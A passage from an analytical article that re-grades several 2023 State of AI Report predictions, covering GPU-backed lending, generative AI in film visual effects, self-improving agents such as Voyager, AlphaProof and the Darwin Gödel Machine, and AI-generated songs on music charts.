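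Neither Databricks, Air Street's own example, nor OpenAI had listed by late October 2026. Databricks could raise the money it needed privately, and investors valued it at $134 billion in December 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

### Prediction 8: GPU debt funds

Air Street predicted that financial institutions would "launch GPU debt funds to replace VC equity dollars for compute funding". Venture capital (VC) firms buy equity, a share of the company, so founders who pay for chips this way give up part of their business. A lender wants only its money back with interest, but young companies often have no profits to repay it from, so the lender needs some other security.

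With GPU-backed debt, the security is the chips and the contracts that pay for their use. A typical loan works as follows:

1. A cloud company signs a contract of several years with a customer such as Microsoft. The customer usually has to pay even if it leaves the chips idle.
2. The cloud company sets up a separate subsidiary to own the chips and hold the contract.
3. Lenders advance most of the purchase price, often in instalments as the chips arrive.
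4. The customer's payments go to the subsidiary, which covers its running costs and repays the lenders before passing anything to its parent.
5. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips and the contract.

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and a lender advances $30,000 of that at 12% interest over four years. The borrower owes about $9,900 a year. If it rents the chip out for 7,000 hours a year at $2.50 an hour and spends $4,000 on power and upkeep, it has $13,500 left, which easily covers the payments. At $1.50 an hour it has only $6,500 left, which isn't enough. It breaks even at just under $2 an hour.

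The contract matters more than the chip because a fixed price protects the lender when newer chips push market rents down. That protection lasts only while the customer keeps paying. If the customer fails because demand for AI has collapsed, the lender has to sell or rent out old chips just when others are doing the same. CoreWeave's lenders depended heavily on one customer, since Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. Delays are also a risk, because a chip earns nothing until the data centre has power.

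#### Whether anyone had taken the debt route

Benaich and Chalmers graded the prediction a miss because there was "no debt route yet". The State of AI Report scorecard still gives that reason, but it is wrong. CoreWeave announced a $2.3 billion loan secured on H100s in August 2023, two months before Air Street made the prediction. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led the loan, and BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle also took part. Two more loans followed well inside the grading window. In April 2024, the Australian bank Macquarie led a $500 million GPU-backed loan to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, and in May, Blackstone and Magnetar led a second, $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave.

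The loans certainly existed, and shortly after the grades came out the Financial Times put the total at more than $11 billion. It is less clear that institutions had launched dedicated funds, since the known lenders mostly used general credit funds they already had. Lambda's loan came through a vehicle set up for the purpose, but a vehicle for one borrower is hardly a fund in the usual sense. A clearer example came only in January 2026, when the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that buys GPUs and leases them to xAI.

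Debt replaced venture equity only in one part of the industry. CoreWeave raised $1.1 billion in equity in May 2024, about a seventh of what it borrowed that month, and venture capital firms were unlikely to have supplied the rest. Companies that develop models still relied mainly on investors. xAI raised $6 billion in equity the same month and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October. This did not change quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its listing and had $131 billion on hand. The arrangement that Benaich and Chalmers did mention, GPUs in exchange for equity, also existed. In 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was reportedly offering its start-ups access to chips on those terms.

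The market has grown a great deal since then. In October 2025, press reports described a plan for the Valor fund to borrow up to $12.5 billion, more than the Financial Times's total for the whole market a year earlier. Totals for 2025 and 2026 are hard to establish because published figures often mix loans on chips with borrowing for buildings and power. The need for outside money is clearer. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. In June 2026, it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter.

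The prediction deserves partial credit. Financial institutions lent billions against GPUs, and some cloud companies used the loans in place of equity they might otherwise have raised. But the lenders didn't launch the funds that Air Street had forecast, and model developers kept selling shares. Lending had already begun when Air Street wrote the prediction, so the dedicated funds were the only new part, which is an argument for grading it a miss. A partial is fairer because the loans grew more than threefold within the window and the prediction was mainly about debt replacing equity, whatever form the lending took. Changing the grade would raise the half-credit rate for the 2023 list by five percentage points.

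## Judging the calls on film effects, self-improving agents and a hit song

The remaining three predictions were about what AI would make or do.

### Prediction 1: generative AI in film effects

Air Street predicted that "a Hollywood-grade production" would use generative AI for visual effects. Visual effects are images that artists create or alter and combine with camera footage. Posters on a set, photographs in a documentary and opening title sequences are not visual effects, even if they are made with AI.

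Benaich and Chalmers ignored this distinction when they explained why they counted the prediction as correct. They wrote that effects had appeared, "largely badly", in Netflix and HBO productions, but named none. They probably meant two cases that had already embarrassed the studios, both covered in Axios' *Hollywood's AI disclosure dilemma* (2024). Netflix's true-crime documentary *What Jennifer Did* contained still photos that AI seemed to have created or altered. According to 404 Media, photos of Jennifer Pan, the accused murderer, flash up while a school friend describes her as happy and confident. HBO's *True Detective: Night Country* used AI-generated posters as props in the background of a scene, one of them for a "2st LIVE Metal U.S. Tour", as The A.V. Club's *Those A.I. posters in True Detective* noted.

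Netflix's own account also contradicts the grade. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that a shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* was the "very first GenAI final footage" in a Netflix original (Netflix, 2025, *FQ2 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts*). The series came out on 30 April 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show*), more than six months after the grading date.

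Benaich and Chalmers could have cited better evidence from two studio films. Warner Bros. released *Furiosa* in May 2024, with Alyla Browne as the young heroine and Anya Taylor-Joy as the adult. *Making young Furiosa* (2024), from the effects magazine befores & afters, describes how the effects company Rising Sun Pictures trained a model on footage of both actors and used it to blend their faces in about 150 shots while keeping Browne's performance intact. The best mix was 70–80% Taylor-Joy, and it changed as the character grew older.

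*Alien: Romulus*, released in August 2024, has an android with the face of Ian Holm, who died in 2020. The crew filmed a mechanical puppet, and the AI company Metaphysic then used machine learning to improve its eyes and mouth, according to befores & afters' *The making of Rook in 'Alien: Romulus'* (2024). The filmmakers could redirect the android's gaze, add blinks and adjust the performance. According to PetaPixel's *'Alien: Romulus' Resurrected Late Actor Ian Holm With AI Technology* (2024), they used scans of the original 1979 film as training data, and software made another actor's recording sound like Holm.

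It is debatable whether this was generative AI. The models produced new images of faces, but from an actor's footage, whereas Air Street's glossary describes generative AI as producing content from prompts. The effects industry uses the term more loosely. VFX Voice's *AI/VFX Roundtable* (2025) applies "generative AI-driven" to the Metaphysic tool that made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger in *Here*, a film released shortly after the grading date.

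Under the looser definition, the prediction was already true before Air Street published it. In June 2023, *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* showed a younger Harrison Ford, whose face the effects company Industrial Light & Magic had made partly with machine learning. The Marvel series *Secret Invasion*, from the same month, is a weaker precedent, because Winter Is Coming cites only its opening credits as an early studio use of generative AI.

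The prediction still counts as a hit, since *Furiosa* and *Alien: Romulus* are certainly Hollywood-grade and the wording does not require a first use. But it was almost certain to come true under the loose definition, and there is no clear case under the strict one within the prediction period.

Studios have since used generative AI much more openly. Sarandos said that AI tools had finished the *El Eternauta* sequence ten times faster than conventional methods, and that the series' budget would not have covered it otherwise. Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that by July 2026, Netflix's creative partners had used generative AI in 300 titles that year, mostly after filming, for work including crowds, opening shots and historical battles. The documentary, *The American Experiment*, contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage that Netflix says it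 made twice as fast and at half the cost.

These figures come from a company explaining its spending to investors, and the 300 titles include any that used the tools, so fewer may have AI footage on screen. But Netflix has also invested in the technology, buying Ben Affleck's film technology company InterPositive in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million.

Acceptance has been slower. The director Guillermo del Toro said in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. The AI-made short film *Thanksgiving Day* won a festival's public vote, but the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash, according to the State of AI Report.

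### Prediction 3: self-improving agents

Air Street predicted that self-improving AI agents would "crush" the state of the art in a complex environment, such as a big-budget game, tool use or science. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to reach a goal. It is self-improving if it gets better at later tasks through its own activity, without people modifying it in between.

An agent can improve itself by saving solutions that worked and reusing them. It can also rewrite its own code, meaning the instructions and tools around its language model. The deepest change is to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. An agent can change these by training on its own successful attempts.

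#### Voyager, the model for the prediction

The prediction probably owes much to Voyager, an agent that plays the building and survival game Minecraft. Benaich's 2023 slides call it the best example of a language model planning in an open-ended world. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around OpenAI's GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures.
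2. Voyager finds the five most relevant programs in its library of skills, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can build on them.
3. Voyager runs the program in the game and returns any errors or messages to GPT-4, such as a note that it needs two more planks.
4. A separate copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests a correction.
5. Voyager saves a successful program to the library. If it is still stuck after four rounds, it asks for another task.

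In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds, against 92 for AutoGPT, the best competitor, which is where the much-quoted figure of 15.3 times faster comes from. For iron tools it was 6.4 times faster. Voyager was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs.

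Self-improvement explains part of Voyager's performance, though its model's weights never changed. When the researchers put Voyager in a new world with four new tasks, it completed each in an average of 18 to 21 rounds. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 and failed one attempt at a diamond pickaxe. The library helped, but much of Voyager's performance came from GPT-4 and the error-checking. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the older GPT-3.5 did, and removing the success check cut the number of items by 73%.

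The comparison was also fairly easy for Voyager to win. The competing agents were designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. The researchers did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen image, because Voyager controlled the game through software commands. Benaich added that GPT-4 had probably been trained on a lot of writing about Minecraft, so the method might not work in other games.

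#### What happened in the window

Benaich and Chalmers graded the prediction a miss, but mentioned "promising work on open-endedness", including strong results in games. One such result was *Odyssey* (2024), another Minecraft agent with a library of skills. It obtained a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of attempts and within ten minutes in 92.5%. This is weak evidence of self-improvement because its researchers supplied a large library in advance. Minecraft was also not a new environment.

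A stronger candidate came from mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and were the first AI systems to reach medal standard.

AlphaProof, which solved three of the four, improved by changing its weights. It searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and trained on the proofs it found. It kept training during the contest by generating variations of the problems and practising on them.

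Even if this is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, the prediction's wording does not exclude it. Air Street presumably had something newer in mind, since DeepMind's Go programs had learned that way years earlier. But Benaich's 2023 slides describe RoboCat, a robot-control model that trained on data it had generated, as "self-improving".

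The prediction therefore deserves partial credit. AlphaProof was self-improving and far ahead of earlier systems, and the prediction named science as a possible field. The prediction isn't a full hit because six contest problems are a narrow test, people had to translate them into Lean, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Changing the grade would add five percentage points to the half-credit rate.

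#### Later systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve tests them and builds on the best versions in the next round. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method of 1969 requires.

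AlphaEvolve mainly collects good programs, as Voyager does, and most of them are for uses other than improving AlphaEvolve. One exception modestly helped Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on. It made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the same month, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of its earlier versions. In each round it picks one, has that version analyze its failures and edit its own code, and tests the result. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test of coding in several programming languages.

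These are large gains from a low start. The underlying language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic had already reported 49% on a version of SWE-bench using that model and a simple set of tools. Newer models scored above 70% that month. The Darwin Gödel Machine had roughly caught up with human engineers, which is impressive but falls short of "crush".

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days. It found around 20 improvements, which together cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent improved a different model, so this was automated research more than self-improvement. The State of AI Report also lists reported scientific discoveries from Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist.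 It rated its 2025 forecast that agents would make a meaningful discovery from start to finish as only partially correct, because experts disagreed about how significant the results were.

The prediction as worded in 2023 would now be met. Companies routinely train their leading models on the models' own successful attempts, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Air Street's open forecasts for 2027 include harder versions of the prediction. One is an agent that halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work, without a model upgrade. Another is an autonomous AI team that beats human-led research on models when both have equal time and computing power.

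### Prediction 9: an AI-generated hit song

Air Street predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, or "the Spotify Top Hits 2024", apparently a playlist of the year's biggest songs. Benaich and Chalmers judged the prediction correct because "Heart on My Sleeve" had supposedly done this in 2023 and another song had reached number 27 in Germany.

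Neither song fits the prediction. In April 2023, an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It spread quickly online, but streaming services removed it within about two weeks, after Universal Music objected, and it never entered the Hot 100. Even if it had, it would have done so six months before Air Street made the prediction.

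The German song was almost certainly "Verknallt in einen Talahon", by the producer Josua Waghubinger, who records as Butterbro. It entered the German top 50 in August 2024. That was a success for an AI-generated song, but the prediction named a US chart and a Spotify list, and number 27 would have been too low even if the German chart had counted.

One song from the prediction window reached the US top ten with help from AI. In November 2023, the Beatles' "Now and Then" got to number 7. The producers used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home recording. But Lennon wrote and sang the part himself, and AI only cleaned up the recording.

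A song should count as AI-generated if AI produced the main vocals or most of the music listeners hear. Human lyrics should not disqualify it, since otherwise few of the well-known cases would count. Waghubinger wrote his own lyrics and used the music generator Udio to produce the rest. "Heart on My Sleeve" is a less clear case, because Ghostwriter wrote and sang it before AI changed the voice.

| Song | What AI did | Notable chart place |
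|---|---|---|
| "Now and Then", the Beatles | Isolated a real voice | No. 7, Billboard Hot 100, November 2023 |
| "Heart on My Sleeve", Ghostwriter | Replaced the singer's voice | None on the Hot 100 |
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon", Butterbro | Produced music and vocals | No. 27 in Germany, according to Air Street |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | Produced music and vocals for a poet's words | No. 1, Billboard R&B Digital Song Sales, 2025 |
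| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | Produced music and vocals | No. 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales, November 2025 |
| "Jag vet, du är inte min", Jacub | Produced much of the song | No. 1, Spotify's Swedish chart, January 2026 |

The two Billboard number ones are weak evidence of mainstream popularity because they were on specialist download charts. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can top such a chart, while the Hot 100 also counts streaming and radio play across all genres. Xania Monet's song did get enough radio play to reach number 30 on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart. The Swedish song is the best evidence that an AI-generated track can become a mainstream hit, because it led a national streaming chart.

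Chart rules can also keep such songs out. Sweden's official chart excluded Jacub's song because AI had generated most of it. In November 2025 Billboard withheld "I Run", a dance track by the British act Haven with AI-altered vocals, during a dispute over whether it imitated a real singer. Haven then released a version with a human vocalist.

The official grade should therefore change from hit to miss. Air Street was right that AI-generated songs would find a large audience, but the prediction set a clear threshold and no song reached it in time. The change would lower the strict and half-credit rates for the 2023 list by ten percentage points each.
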